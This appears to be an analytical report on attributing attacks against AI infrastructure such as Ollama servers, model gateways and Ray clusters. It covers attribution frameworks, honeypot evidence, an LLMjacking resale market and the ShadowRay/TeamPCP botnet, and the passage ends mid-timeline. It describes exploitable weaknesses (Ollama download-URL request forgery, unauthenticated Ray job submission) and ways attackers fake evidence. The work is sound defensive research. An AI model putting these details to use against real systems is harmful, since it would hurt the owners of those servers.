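# Attribution and classification of coordinated campaigns against AI development infrastructure

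## The targets, and how analysts turn intrusions into named groups

Cyber attribution means establishing who is responsible for an intrusion into a computer system. It can range from concluding that the same people broke into two servers to naming a suspect or a government, and much published attribution does not go as far as naming either. The intrusions discussed here all targeted AI development infrastructure, meaning the computing clusters, model servers, model gateways, code repositories, build pipelines and software packages used to build and run AI systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the software around AI models as a primary target for attackers, and the leading models themselves as still hard to compromise directly.

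Much of this software is new. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent, lists the main types: model servers such as Ollama and vLLM, which run a language model on the owner's own hardware; Ray, which spreads computing jobs across many machines; MLflow, which tracks machine-learning experiments; and gateways, which pass requests to many model providers through a single address. Individuals and small teams with little security expertise often run these programs and leave them open to the internet.

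### What one foothold yields

The simplest gain for an attacker is computing power. An attacker who finds a model server without a password can use its expensive graphics processors, copy or tamper with its models and, where the software lets users run code, take over the machine. *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape* (Morag, 2026) describes a criminal group that broke into exposed Ray dashboards and similar services in December 2025. The group used the captured machines to relay traffic and scan for more victims, and it also aimed to steal data, extort victims and mine cryptocurrency.

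Credentials are a more valuable target because these systems hold so many of them. A gateway needs an API key (a secret string that gives access to a paid service) for every model provider it serves. A build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes software, needs passwords for cloud accounts and a token for releasing new versions. In March 2026, attackers planted malicious code in several widely used projects, including the model gateway LiteLLM. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, they took cloud keys and tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub from victims' build environments. Google also warned that victims' model API keys might be exposed.

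An attacker with a project's publishing token can release a poisoned version of a package under the project's own name, and every organisation that installs the update becomes a victim. MITRE ATT&CK's *TeamPCP* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, records a case in which the compromised release process gave malicious packages the project's genuine cryptographic signature. A hundred victims with nothing visible in common may therefore trace back to one stolen token. Conversely, several unrelated intruders may find the same open server in the same week.

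### From an intrusion to a culprit

Analysts attribute intrusions in steps, and each step needs new evidence because it makes a larger claim. *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023), written for the security firm Mandiant, distinguishes three tiers. Tactical attribution links technical traces, such as addresses and domains, to one another. Operational profiling describes the party behind them, such as a loose band of amateurs or a coordinated criminal group with sophisticated tools. Strategic attribution identifies that party by naming a person or the operation's sponsor.

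Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published a framework that sets requirements for each stage. The first stage is the activity cluster, a set of intrusions linked by shared evidence. Two related events, such as the same malicious file appearing at two banks, are usually enough. The analyst must write down why the link is more than coincidence, but doesn't need to know who was responsible. A campaign is a set of intrusions that share a purpose and time period and that analysts judge to be coordinated, so identifying one requires some understanding of what the attackers were after.

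A campaign is also different from the threat actor, which is the person, group or organisation responsible for it. CrowdStrike's *Early Bird Catches the Wormhole* uses separate names for the two. StellarParticle is the campaign connected with the 2020 compromise of the software maker SolarWinds, and COZY BEAR is the group that CrowdStrike associates with it.

To attribute a cluster to a single actor, Unit 42's analysts look beyond general resemblance to the exact commands an intruder typed, unusual server settings, patterns in domain registrations, and changes in habits over time. Gradual change suggests one actor refining its methods, whereas a sudden break may mean that the cluster contains two. The analysts normally observe a cluster for at least six months to avoid attributing unrelated opportunistic events to one actor, though a major incident with extensive forensic evidence can shorten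 the wait. The cluster then becomes a "temporary threat group". A permanent name requires high confidence, several reliable sources and a consistent record across campaigns, and a review board examines the findings before any promotion. The process can take years. According to Anvilogic, a security company, one espionage group entered Unit 42's records as a numbered cluster in June 2023, became a temporary group in May 2024 and later received the name Phantom Taurus.

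Other companies have built similar safeguards. Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes how TrendAI uses a temporary stage between clustering intrusions and naming a group, scores its evidence, and tests its analysts' conclusions for bias.

Identifying the person or state behind an actor is harder still. Malware and server addresses show what someone did and with what equipment. To identify that person, investigators generally need account records, payments, seized devices or testimony. To name a state, they need evidence of who ordered the work or received its results. Many defenders don't need to know either. Collier and Ronis point out that an organisation that only wants to detect and block an attack can stop at tactical attribution, but a government planning to act against the attackers has to go further.

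### The Diamond Model

Unit 42's framework rests on an older method. Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, a technical report for the US Department of Defense, proposed a standard form for recording intrusions. The basic unit is the event, in which an adversary uses a capability (a tool or technique) over some infrastructure (servers, domains, accounts) against a victim. These four features are the corners of the diamond. Formally, an event is a list of pairs:

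E = ⟨⟨adversary, c₁⟩, ⟨capability, c₂⟩, ⟨infrastructure, c₃⟩, ⟨victim, c₄⟩, …⟩

Each c is the analyst's confidence in that entry, and the dots stand for further details such as the time and the result. Most entries are blank at first, and the adversary usually stays blank longest. Caltagirone and colleagues also divide the adversary into the operator, who carries out the intrusion, and the customer, who benefits from it. The operator and customer may be the same person.

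In an invented example of the model in use, a university (the victim) finds a cryptocurrency miner (the capability) on its Ray cluster. The miner contains a domain name that leads to a server address (the infrastructure). A start-up then finds the same address in its firewall logs, because a different program has been sending API keys there from the start-up's model gateway. Analysts call this movement from corner to corner "pivoting", and each move produces a hypothesis that still needs testing.

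Do the two intrusions belong together? The answer depends on the question, which may be whether they share an operator, or only whether they share a malware author. The analyst therefore fixes the question first, then picks the features that bear on it and gives each a weight above 0 and up to 1. Caltagirone and colleagues write the grouping as a function:

AGC(PR, FV, ET) → {AG₁, AG₂, …, AGₙ}

PR stands for the question, FV for the weighted features, and ET for the recorded events, including the ordered chains of events that lead through a single victim. The output is a set of clusters, which the report calls activity groups. In the report's worked example, two chains of events join the same group only if both contain the same three-step procedure and share a server address and a malware file, with at least medium confidence.

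In the hypothetical case, the shared server address alone is weak evidence of a common operator. If both programs also carry the same unusual encryption key, an analyst has good reason to merge the cases. But if the analyst then learns that a criminal vendor sells both programs with that key and rents the server to anyone who pays, the shared features point to a common supplier, and the analyst should split the cluster.

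As a working rule, analysts merge two groups when coincidence, public tools and rented servers all poorly explain the overlap and nothing contradicts a single operator. They split a group when one of those becomes a better explanation than a single operator. Caltagirone and colleagues regard this regrouping as normal maintenance, because an event placed in the wrong group tends to lead analysts to put more events there.

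### Why one group has several names

A label often shows how far the analysis has got. Mandiant, which now belongs to Google, gives an early cluster a number prefixed with UNC, short for "uncategorized". This lets its analysts publish before they have settled who is responsible. For example, they wrote about the SolarWinds intruders as UNC2452 soon after the 2020 compromise, and merged that cluster into the known group APT29 many months later. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat" and marks a state-backed group, while FIN marks a financially motivated one.

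In July 2026 Google began replacing those numbers with two-word names. The second word gives the group's category: CASTLE for China, RELIC for Russia, NEPTUNE for North Korea, ION for Iran, and COMET for criminals (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System*, 2026). Google still uses UNC numbers for clusters at an early stage.

Unit 42's temporary labels include a code for motive. For example, CL-STA-0001 would be a cluster of suspected state activity, and TGR-CRI-0001 would be a temporary group of criminals. UNK marks an unknown motive and MIX a mixture. Fully named actors get a constellation name, such as Stately Taurus. CrowdStrike uses animnames. Fortuna's *Threat Actor Naming Conventions* (2023) lists BEAR for Russia, PANDA for China, CHOLLIMA for North Korea and SPIDER for criminals, among others. Microsoft used to label new groups with the prefix DEV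 and a number, but now uses weather names whose family word shows origin or motive, as Packetlabs' *APT Mustang Panda Stolen Pencil Threat Actor Names Demystified* explains.

CrowdStrike calls APT29 Cozy Bear, Microsoft calls it Midnight Blizzard, and Google has called it ICE RELIC since July 2026. MITRE ATT&CK lists five other names for TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the LiteLLM compromise: PCPCat, ShellForce, DeadCatx3, SHADOW-WATER-058 and UNC6780.

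Branding is probably one reason the names differ, but a better one is that each company sees different victims and traffic, applies its own standards, and draws the boundary of a group where its own evidence ends. Two names may therefore overlap without covering the same activity, and Google's analysts warn that an exact match between companies' groups is rare. Treating such names as synonyms can make them meaningless. Collier and Ronis cite "Winnti", which lost most of its meaning as different organisations applied it to loosely related activity. Microsoft and CrowdStrike have since started a joint project to map their names onto each other's, with Google and Unit 42 contributing. According to Greg Otto of the news site CyberScoop, the project aims to translate between the naming systems without requiring any company to give up its own.

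### Confidence levels

A confidence level is the analyst's stated degree of certainty in a judgement, usually low, moderate or high. Google Threat Intelligence's product documentation page *Suspected Attribution* links attribution labels to confidence levels and kinds of evidence. "Confirmed" means full confidence that activity belongs to a group. "Suspected" means moderate or high confidence, for example because several good pieces of evidence overlap. "Possible Association" means low confidence, which may be because there is only a single overlap, because many attackers share the same habits, or because Google could see only part of the case.

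Unit 42 assigns its levels by grading every item twice on a scale called the Admiralty System. A letter from A to F rates the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the credibility of the information, where 1 means independent sources have confirmed it. An item graded A2 counts for much more than one graded C3.

An analyst may be highly confident that a Russian state sponsor ordered an operation but much less sure which Russian group carried it out, so a headline with only the words "high confidence" omits which claim the confidence applies to. Similarly, an analyst can be right that one group is a more likely culprit than another even when the evidence for both is modest. CrowdStrike's *STARDUST CHOLLIMA Likely Compromises Axios npm Package* made a comparison of this kind between two North Korean groups.

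### Kinds of evidence, and how to fake them

The attackers' infrastructure is usually the first evidence analysts have, and it is among the easiest to misread. Attackers rent servers, share them and work through hijacked machines, so the address in a victim's logs may belong to another victim. Unit 42 by default grades an IP address 4, "doubtfully true", and raises the grade if, for example, the address is written into the malware and the malware is actively communicating with it. Domain registration details are often false, but they can still help analysts trace an attacker who reuses the same false identity.

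Identical code proves that two intruders had the same file, but they may still be different people, especially when the code is public. For example, MITRE ATT&CK records that TeamPCP released the source code of its worm, a self-spreading program, for others to use. Unpublished code, unusual settings and repeated typing errors are better evidence, though a careful impostor can plant them.

A group's general habits do little to identify it. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) tested whether the behaviours recorded in two large public databases could distinguish the groups listed there. Even with exploited vulnerabilities and further techniques added from threat reports, 64% of the groups had no behaviour unique to them.

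Cryptographic keys can be much stronger evidence, depending on whether the analyst has the public or the private key. Malware often carries a public key that encrypts stolen data so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Anyone can copy the public key from a sample, but without the private key they could not read the data they stole. The same public key in two attacks therefore suggests that the same party expected to read the data from both, unless the second attacker wanted only to cause damage or to frame the first. Proof that someone holds the private key is stronger still, because an impostor would have to steal the key or be given it.

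Timing can suggest that attacks are linked, but attackers can easily manipulate it. Two attacks an hour apart may come from one operator, or from two unrelated operators who read the same vulnerability notice that morning. Attackers can also fake timestamps, as TeamPCP did when it copied the author names, email addresses and times of genuine code changes onto its own. If the victims share an industry, that may indicate the attacker's purpose, but Unit 42 first checks whether they simply ran the same vulnerable software, and whether someone picked them to throw suspicion on another group.

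Anyone can publicly claim responsibility for an attack, and criminals gain reputation by claiming large ones, including those they didn't carry out. A claim is more credible when it comes with something only the intruder should have, such as unpublished stolen files, although someone else may have obtained those files from the intruder.

Logs held by a provider (a cloud host, a package registry, a model company) are harder to forge, because the attacker has to tamper with a system outside the victim's control. They record which account acted, from where and when. But if the account was stolen, the log shows its rightful owner. Outsiders can also seldom inspect these records.

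Human sources include informants, intercepted conversations and suspects who talk. They can supply names and roles, which machines rarely hold. Caltagirone and colleagues mention the "Phonemasters", a hacking group whose calls and modem traffic the FBI monitored until it had identified more members, their victims and their tools. Few investigators have such access, and people lie, boast and bargain for lighter sentences.

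### Six criteria for an organised group

Whether the attackers are organised is a separate question from who they are. An organised group consists of several people who sustain operations over time with shared tools, divided work and a way to use the proceeds. An opportunistic attacker takes whatever exposed system a scan finds and has no lasting plan. Six criteria distinguish the two.

| Criterion | Organised group | Opportunistic attacker |
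|---|---|---|
| Continuity | The same operators stay active for months, across campaigns, and rebuild after defenders block them | Activity follows one scan or one new vulnerability and stops when access ends |
| Shared control of assets | Separate intrusions depend on keys, servers, accounts or private code under common control | Intrusions rely on public tools and on servers that anyone can rent |
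| Coordination between targets | Access from one victim opens the way to the next, or attacks on several victims follow one plan | Each intrusion stands alone, in the order in which the scan found the victims |
| Division of work | Different people write tools, break in, negotiate and sell | One person does everything, or runs a finished tool that someone else wrote |
| Target selection | Attackers choose victims for what they hold or whom they can reach | Attackers take any system that happens to be open |
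| Route to profit or intelligence | Attackers have an established way to use the proceeds: extortion, buyers, partners or a state customer | Attackers take whatever the machine yields at once, or have no use for the access |

Continuity here refers to the people behind the intrusions, since malware can circulate long after its authors have stopped. It also differs from persistence against a single victim. In the early 1990s, for example, an intruder nicknamed "Berferd" kept returning despite technical countermeasures and attempts at public shaming, and the intrusions ended only after someone telephoned the hackers' mothers.

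Caltagirone and colleagues distinguish victims of opportunity from victims of interest. An attacker would hardly notice losing access to the first kind, but would spend resources to regain access to the second. The same victim can move from one category to the other. For example, a worm may infect a machine at random, and its operator may then discover that the machine belongs to someone important. Analysts therefore have to say whether they are describing the break-in or the attacker's decision to stay.

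Work can also be divided among several clusters, each with its own tools and operators but funded and directed by the same source. Caltagirone and colleagues call these clusters an activity group family. The links between them are mostly non-technical, so analysts may find those links in payments and instructions even when they can't find them in malware.

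## Exposed model servers: telling organised scanning from opportunistic probing

A scan for open model servers leaves only requests, which almost anyone could have sent, whereas intruders who hijack a Ray cluster leave malware that analysts can study. Ghiette and Doerr point out in *Clustering Payloads* that free tools such as Masscan and Zmap let anyone scan the whole internet within hours. In January 2026, two security companies nevertheless attributed such scans. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* attributed one campaign to probable researchers and another to a professional attacker. Pillar Security described a criminal trade in stolen model access and traced it to someone called "Hecker".

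### What a decoy server records

Both companies collected their evidence with honeypots, decoy servers that imitate vulnerable ones. A decoy has no real users, so almost every visitor is a scanner of some kind. GreyNoise's decoys imitated Ollama servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026.

For each session, a decoy can record the time, the source address, the full request and how the sender's software built the request. Analysts reduce the last of these to a short code called a client fingerprint. A JA4H fingerprint describes a web request. For example, a code beginning po11nn060000 means a POST request (one that submits data) over version 1.1 of the web protocol, with no cookie, no referring page, six headers and no stated language. A JA4T fingerprint describes how the sender's computer opened the connection, including the most data it will accept in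 one packet. Neither code contains information about the person running the software.

### The call-back campaign

Ollama downloads models that requesters specify by name. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* explains that a requester can supply a web address instead, and the server will contact that address, even from inside a private network. An attacker could use this weakness, a form of server-side request forgery, to explore machines behind a company's firewall or to make the server load a malicious model. GreyNoise saw scanners try it on the Ollama decoys, along with a similar trick against software that receives text messages through Twilio.

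The scanner gives each target a different web address, then checks which addresses receive a visit to find out which attempts worked. In this campaign, the addresses belonged to Interactsh, a free tool from the security company ProjectDiscovery. GreyNoise counted 580 of these call-back domains.

The campaign ran from October 2025 into January 2026, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. GreyNoise's post gives no total for it, but 80,469 of the recorded sessions belonged to the other campaign in the post, which leaves at most 10,934 for this one. The requests came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, and 99% of the attacks had the JA4H code described above. GreyNoise concluded that the senders shared an automated tool, probably ProjectDiscovery's free vulnerability scanner Nuclei, and ran it on rented servers rather than a network of hijacked machines. It thought they were "probably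 security researchers or bug bounty hunters" (bug bounty hunters report flaws to companies for a reward). Because of the scale and the Christmas timing, it suspected that they were going beyond what they had permission to do.

Holiday timing is weak evidence either way. Attackers like holidays because fewer defenders are at work, but amateurs also have more free time then, and a scheduled scan runs regardless of the date.

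### Why addresses and fingerprints don't count people

GreyNoise treats the 62 addresses as one campaign, mainly, in its published reasoning, because they share a fingerprint. But a fingerprint produced by a public scanner shows which tool was used, not who ran it. If someone publishes a ready-made Nuclei test for the Ollama weakness, hundreds of unrelated people can run it in the same week, and their requests will look alike. The call-back domains have the same problem, because Interactsh uses six shared domains by default, including oast.pro and oast.live, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev. All six are among the seven domains that GreyNoise advised defenders to block.

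A JA4T match can be misleading. GreyNoise Labs' machine-written *Weekly OAST* report (2026) for the week ending 20 February lists one JA4T code on 12 addresses, with hosts as far apart as Vietnam and Luxembourg, and finds no infrastructure shared between their campaigns. The meaning of that code is also unsettled. GreyNoise's January post took its unusually large packet size as a sign of a VPN or tunnel, but GreyNoise Labs (2026), the company's research blog, has since linked the code both to Nuclei and to traffic that a container cluster routes through its own internal network.

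Counting each address as a separate attacker is a mistake. In late January 2026, GreyNoise Labs recorded a search for Citrix login pages from 63,189 addresses. One Microsoft cloud address sent 36% of the traffic, and most of the rest came from home internet connections that each appeared once. That pattern is typical of a paid proxy service, which sends each request through a different home connection, so one customer's traffic can appear to come from many unrelated sources.

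Better evidence comes from details that a shared tool wouldn't reproduce. In a French address range belonging to the hosting company Bucklog, GreyNoise Labs found 74 machines with the same operating-system image, 25 of which had security certificates numbered and dated in sequence. Somebody had built them as a set, but the analysts still couldn't say who was using them. In an earlier post on the same range, they had thought a criminal tenant more likely than a customer whose cluster had been hijacked or the hosting company itself.

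The call-back domains can provide similar detail. The random-looking string in front of oast.pro encodes the time, an identifier for the machine that ran the scanner, and the number of the running process. An analysis on rud.is (2025) decoded four days of such traffic from October 2025 and found 21 machine identifiers across 126 source addresses. The busiest address had sent 968 requests under four campaign labels, all with the same machine identifier. Machine identifiers are a much better basis for grouping requests than the parent domain, but the number of identifiers doesn't show how many people are involved. One person may own several machines, a copied virtual machine may keep its identifier, and other systems may resend an old request with the original string inside. GreyNoise Labs suspected such resending when one label arrived from 204 addresses in early February.

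GreyNoise's January post omits the number of machine identifiers in its 580 domains. One identifier across most of the 62 addresses would make a single operator likely, whereas dozens, each tied to its own addresses and dates, would suggest many people using the same public test. Without that number, we can't tell whether the call-back campaign was a coordinated set of intrusions.

### The model-mapping campaign

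GreyNoise was more worried about a search that began on 28 December 2025. Over eleven days, two IP addresses generated 80,469 sessions on the decoys, with requests for at least 73 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral, Qwen and Grok. The requests used both OpenAI's and Google's formats. GreyNoise believes the searchers were looking for misconfigured gateways that would let a stranger use a paid model at the owner's expense.

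| Prompt | Times sent |
|---|---|
| "hi" | 32,716 |
| How many US states there are | 27,778 |
| The same question, plus today's date and the model's name | 17,979 |
| An empty message | 8,073 |
| How many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" | 2,024 |

These counts add up to 88,570, more than the number of sessions, so some sessions probably contained several prompts. The questions are harmless and take little compute to answer, and GreyNoise thinks their purpose was to learn which model answered without triggering an alert. The question about states has a short, known answer, which would expose a server that returns canned text. Weaker models often get the strawberry question wrong.

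GreyNoise grouped the two addresses by what they did and when, and published no client fingerprint specific to this campaign. It called the operator a "professional threat actor" because sensors had previously recorded over four million hits from the addresses and linked them to attempts on more than 200 known vulnerabilities. GreyNoise inferred that the operator was using the search to build a list of targets for later break-ins.

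The past behaviour of these addresses is relevant, but they were rented, one from 1337 Services and the other from Pfcloud, and someone else may have been using them at the time. The inference would be stronger if the vulnerability scans and the model queries came from the same machine configuration without a break between them.

The number of requests is weaker evidence than GreyNoise suggests when it says that so many "represent investment". They average one every twelve seconds over eleven days, and one person with a short script could send that many. However, the same servers may have sent far more requests to machines that GreyNoise doesn't run.

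Didier Stevens, a handler at the SANS Internet Storm Center, saw the question about states in his own honeypot logs. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) interpreted it as a search for open models by people who wanted to use them, not necessarily to break in. His sighting confirms that the search reached beyond GreyNoise's sensors, but his explanation points to much less ambitious actors.

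### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Using a model server or paid account without permission is called "LLMjacking". *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), written for Pillar Security, describes it as a supply chain with a scanner that finds open servers, a validator that tests them, and a marketplace called silver.inc that sells the access. Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026.

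Only part of that traffic concerns silver.inc. By late January, 60% of it came from a search for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to files, databases and other tools. Cohen and Fogel attribute this search to a different actor and report no confirmed connection between the two. Their average of 972 sessions a day is wrong for the stated period, since 35,000 sessions over 40 days is 875 a day.

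The evidence linking scanning to validation is timing. Tests attributed to silver.inc followed public scanning by two to eight hours on average. Cohen and Fogel acknowledge that the operation may run its own scanner or may just read Shodan and Censys, two search engines that index internet-connected machines. In the second case, legitimate public services would be doing the scanning that forms the first stage of the "criminal supply chain".

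A shared address range links the validation tests to the marketplace. Someone at 204.76.203.125 tried made-up keys such as "sk-test-1234" and asked servers to list their models. Silver.inc sat in the same block of 256 addresses, at what Pillar calls a bulletproof host, a provider that ignores complaints. Pillar counts the thousands of abuse reports against this host as evidence for its attribution, but the reports also suggest that the host has many other criminal customers, any of whom could have run the tests.

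The resale business is much better documented. Silver.inc advertised on Discord and Telegram, accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal, and offered access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40 to 60%. Pillar hasn't shown where silver.inc got that access. An open Ollama server usually runs freely available models, so it can't by itself supply a paid one. A misconfigured gateway or API keys stolen elsewhere could. An investigator could test the link by buying access from silver.inc, sending a unique sentence through it and checking whether the sentence reached a decoy server. Cohen and Fogel don't report doing this.

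Pillar names "Hecker" because silver.inc's administration page greeted visitors with "Hiii I'm Hecker". That is good evidence that whoever controls the page uses the alias, or wants visitors to think so. Pillar also found that silver.inc shared Cloudflare nameservers and email-authentication settings with nexeonai.com, a service that others had accused of attacking its competitors. The nameserver match is weak evidence because Cloudflare uses the same nameservers for many customers. The email settings would be stronger evidence if both sites sent their authentication reports to the same private mailbox. The security company Wiz (2026) lists Hecker as the actor in its incident database, but the entry cites only Pillar's post, so it isn't independent confirmation.

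Pillar's wording leaves open whether this is one group. The blog post refers to "three interconnected threat actors", while the longer version describes Hecker as operating the whole chain. Separate traders would leave much the same traces if one ran a public index of open servers, another tested the servers and sold lists of working ones, and a shop bought those lists.

The address that Pillar calls the validator, 204.76.203.125, is also one of the two addresses in the model-mapping campaign that GreyNoise reported, where it sent 30,514 sessions. Pillar and GreyNoise used separate decoys and saw this address testing model servers in overlapping periods, so they were probably watching the same operation. If so, resale explains the requests better than GreyNoise's theory of a target list for break-ins, because a seller has to know which model answers and whether it works. But the other address,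 which sent 62% of the campaign's traffic, belongs to a different host and lies outside the range that Pillar connects to silver.inc.

### The three campaigns against the six criteria

| Criterion | Call-back campaign | Model-mapping campaign | Operation Bizarre Bazaar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | About three months of probing, perhaps by many people | Eleven days; the addresses' longer history may belong to other customers | Several weeks; the shop was still open when Pillar published |
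| Shared control of assets | A common fingerprint, probably from a public tool | Two addresses with matching behaviour and timing | Tester and shop in one address range; some settings shared with another site |
| Coordination between targets | None shown | One list of models, but no victim led to another | Tests follow public scans; no victim led to another |
| Division of work | None shown | None shown | Three roles claimed, but one person could test and sell |
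| Target selection | Whatever was exposed | Any server that might relay requests to a model | Whatever the public indexes listed |
| Route to profit or intelligence | None seen, though a bounty is possible | None seen, though resale would fit | A working shop, with its source of supply unproven |

Decoys reveal little about how attackers choose targets, because no attacker can target a decoy because of who owns it. Real victims wouldn't help much either. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* found that exposed Ollama servers are a mixed population, with 32% on the largest cloud platforms and another 32% on telecom and home networks. Cohen and Fogel argue that sustained high volume rules out opportunistic scanning, but an automated search of everything in a public index would also produce sustained high volume.

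The evidence supports moderate confidence that one operator ran the model-mapping campaign and that silver.inc was an organised business in the limited sense of having a shop, advertising and a way to take payment. It supports only low confidence that the campaign and the business were part of the same operation. None of it shows several people working as a group.

### Researchers who look like attackers

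The six criteria don't measure intent. A university team that scans the internet every week has continuity, shared servers and divided work, and may well be better organised than a thief. The requests in the call-back campaign don't show intent either, because a researcher and an attacker would use the same Nuclei test and call-back service. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* dropped GreyNoise's caution and presented the probable researchers as a "threat actor".

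Zenity Labs studied the same weakness a few months later and reached the opposite conclusion. Between 24 March and 11 April 2026, its decoys received a few dozen of these Ollama requests from three addresses. Zenity considered whether they came from bug-bounty hunters, but concluded that they were hostile reconnaissance because the malware-checking service VirusTotal had flagged the addresses and one was an exit from the anonymity network Tor. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI*, which covers other searches for model servers, makes a similar argument based on VirusTotal having flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. But anyone who probes strangers' servers on a large scale is likely to be flagged, whatever their purpose, and a Tor exit carries the traffic of many unrelated people.

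Some researchers identify themselves in their requests and stop when asked. This is weak evidence of good intent, since an attacker can copy the label and a bounty hunter has little reason to include one. Whether the sender has permission is a better test. A bounty programme covers the systems of a named company, so no such programme authorises a scan of every reachable Ollama server. Someone who runs such a scan is careless about rules but not necessarily a criminal.

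The visitor's behaviour after a successful probe is the most useful evidence. A decoy can make the requested call-back, so that the scanner records the decoy as vulnerable. A researcher should then stop, and might warn the owner or publish the result, whereas an attacker would return and order the server to fetch a model from a hostile source. Zenity, whose decoys had recorded only the probing, describes an older Ollama flaw that lets such a model overwrite files and take over the machine.

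For the model-mapping campaign, the equivalent would be a decoy gateway that appears to offer a paid model and contains an API key planted nowhere else. Someone measuring exposure would send a few test questions and leave, while someone looking for free computing would return with real work. A reseller's customers would send unrelated prompts in many styles at all hours. If the planted key was then offered for sale or used from an unrelated address, investigators could link the scan to the trade in access without relying on who rents which server.

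## Ray clusters: tracing a botnet back to an older group

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Oligo argued that TeamPCP had built a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under common control) out of Ray clusters in 2025, and that its history went back to 2020. They based this on malware, server addresses and connection records. Their argument links three names, IronErn440, TeamPCP and TA-NATALSTATUS, and the evidence is much stronger for some of the links than for others.

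### How strangers could run code on Ray

A Ray user submits a job to the cluster's dashboard, usually on port 8265, and the job contains a command for the cluster to run. In the versions at issue, the dashboard didn't authenticate users, so anyone who could reach it over the internet could run any command with a single web request. If the command failed, the attacker could find the reason in the job logs, then use Ray's scheduler to run a working version on every machine in the cluster.

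Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022*, named after the flaw's number in the public vulnerability catalogue, records that Ray's developer, Anyscale, considers the report irrelevant because its documentation restricts Ray to strictly controlled networks. Anyscale therefore issued guidance instead of a direct fix. According to TechTarget, it also planned to add authentication but gave no date. An advisory from the code-hosting company GitLab now links to Ray documentation on access tokens, which don't protect clusters still running older versions.

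In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers were already using the flaw in a campaign it called ShadowRay. They had controlled some machines for at least seven months. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists targets in education, cryptocurrency and biopharma. The September date seems to come from an attacker's address that had been accepting connections since 5 September, which suggests but doesn't prove that break-ins had begun by then. The first cryptocurrency miner that Oligo noticed dated only from 21 February 2024.

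### The IronErn440 botnet

Oligo's researchers found new attacks through the same flaw in early November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) attributed them to "entirely new threat actors" operating as IronErn440. An account called ironern440 hosted the attackers' scripts on GitLab.

The attackers first sent dashboards a command that made the cluster contact an Interactsh address, the same call-back method that scanners used on Ollama servers. Clusters that responded received the full malware. It used only about 60% of the available processors to mine cryptocurrency, to avoid attention, and disguised the miner as a system process. The attackers also opened reverse shells, connections from a victim's machine to the attacker's server that let the attacker type commands. Every 15 minutes the hijacked machines fetched the latest script from GitLab. They also searched for other open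 clusters, so the botnet could spread by itself. One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

GitLab removed the account on 5 November. The attackers had a new repository on GitHub by 10 November, and when GitHub removed it on 17 November, they opened another within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz took the speed as a sign of automation, although a person with a saved copy of the files could do the same. Either way, the rebuilding is good evidence of continuity, because the attackers returned to the same botnet after each removal.

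The botnet's size is unknown. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some of those servers were honeypots, and the two researchers published no total for the servers that attackers had taken over.

Rival attackers also hijacked the same clusters, where they killed each other's miners and blocked each other's mining pools. When Lumelsky and Elbaz found reverse shells going to several ports, they couldn't tell whether one operator had set up backups or several were competing. Two server addresses found on the same cluster may therefore belong to rivals, which makes it harder to connect the botnet to any other group.

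### PCPcat and the TeamPCP name

The Hacker News (2026) credits Beelzebub with the first account of TeamPCP, published in December 2025 under the name Operation PCPcat. The PCPcat worm spread through exposed Ray dashboards, Docker and Kubernetes (which run and manage packaged software), Redis databases, and React2Shell, a newly disclosed flaw in web applications built with Next.js.

Rubrik Zero Labs' *PCPcat Campaign* (2025) explains how the worm set up its relays and scanners. Each hijacked machine downloaded a script called proxy.sh, which added the machine to a pool of relays that the attackers could hide behind or rent out. On Ray, the worm submitted a job that fetched the same script. On Kubernetes, it used credentials from the first container to enter the others.

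Published victim counts measure different things. *59K Servers Hacked in 48 Hours* (Underhill, 2025) reports that researchers found more than 59,000 compromised Next.js servers in less than two days. Morag repeats other researchers' total of at least 60,000 and says it matches TeamPCP's own statements, but those statements are weak evidence because the group was trying to build a reputation. Morag's own count, from the Docker part of the campaign, is 185 servers. Rubrik Zero Labs' figures of 750 and 10,000 are how many scanning tasks the malware could run at once. None of these figures shows how many Ray clusters the worm captured.

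On most of the 185 servers, the attackers had installed a container whose start-up command printed the addresses of two Telegram channels, one of them TeamPCP's. The same command then downloaded proxy.sh from 67.217.57.240. Morag found that address on 182 of the servers and identified it as the main command-and-control server, from which the attackers directed the others.

Attacks peaked around Christmas, and the infrastructure was then mostly inactive while the group publicised its thefts. By February 2026 TeamPCP's Telegram channel had about 700 members. That channel and a related one, ShellForce, had together released 30 files of stolen data. On 8 January ShellForce claimed a breach of 2.3 million candidate records from the Vietnamese recruitment site JobsGO.

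There is less evidence that the group made money. Morag found that the mining seemed to earn little, that the stolen data needed more work before anyone could profit from it, and that the group's claims of ransomware attacks were unverified. This is what was known about the group a month before it began compromising widely used software projects.

### From IronErn440 to the Ray botnet

In *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2026) re-examined the botnet using GitLab login data. The accounts ironern440 and least3654 had both logged in from 103.127.134.124, an Indonesian IP address that had also received reverse shells from hijacked Ray clusters.

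| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October to 2 November | The address receives shells from the first victim |
| 2 November | All shells on the first victim's cluster end |
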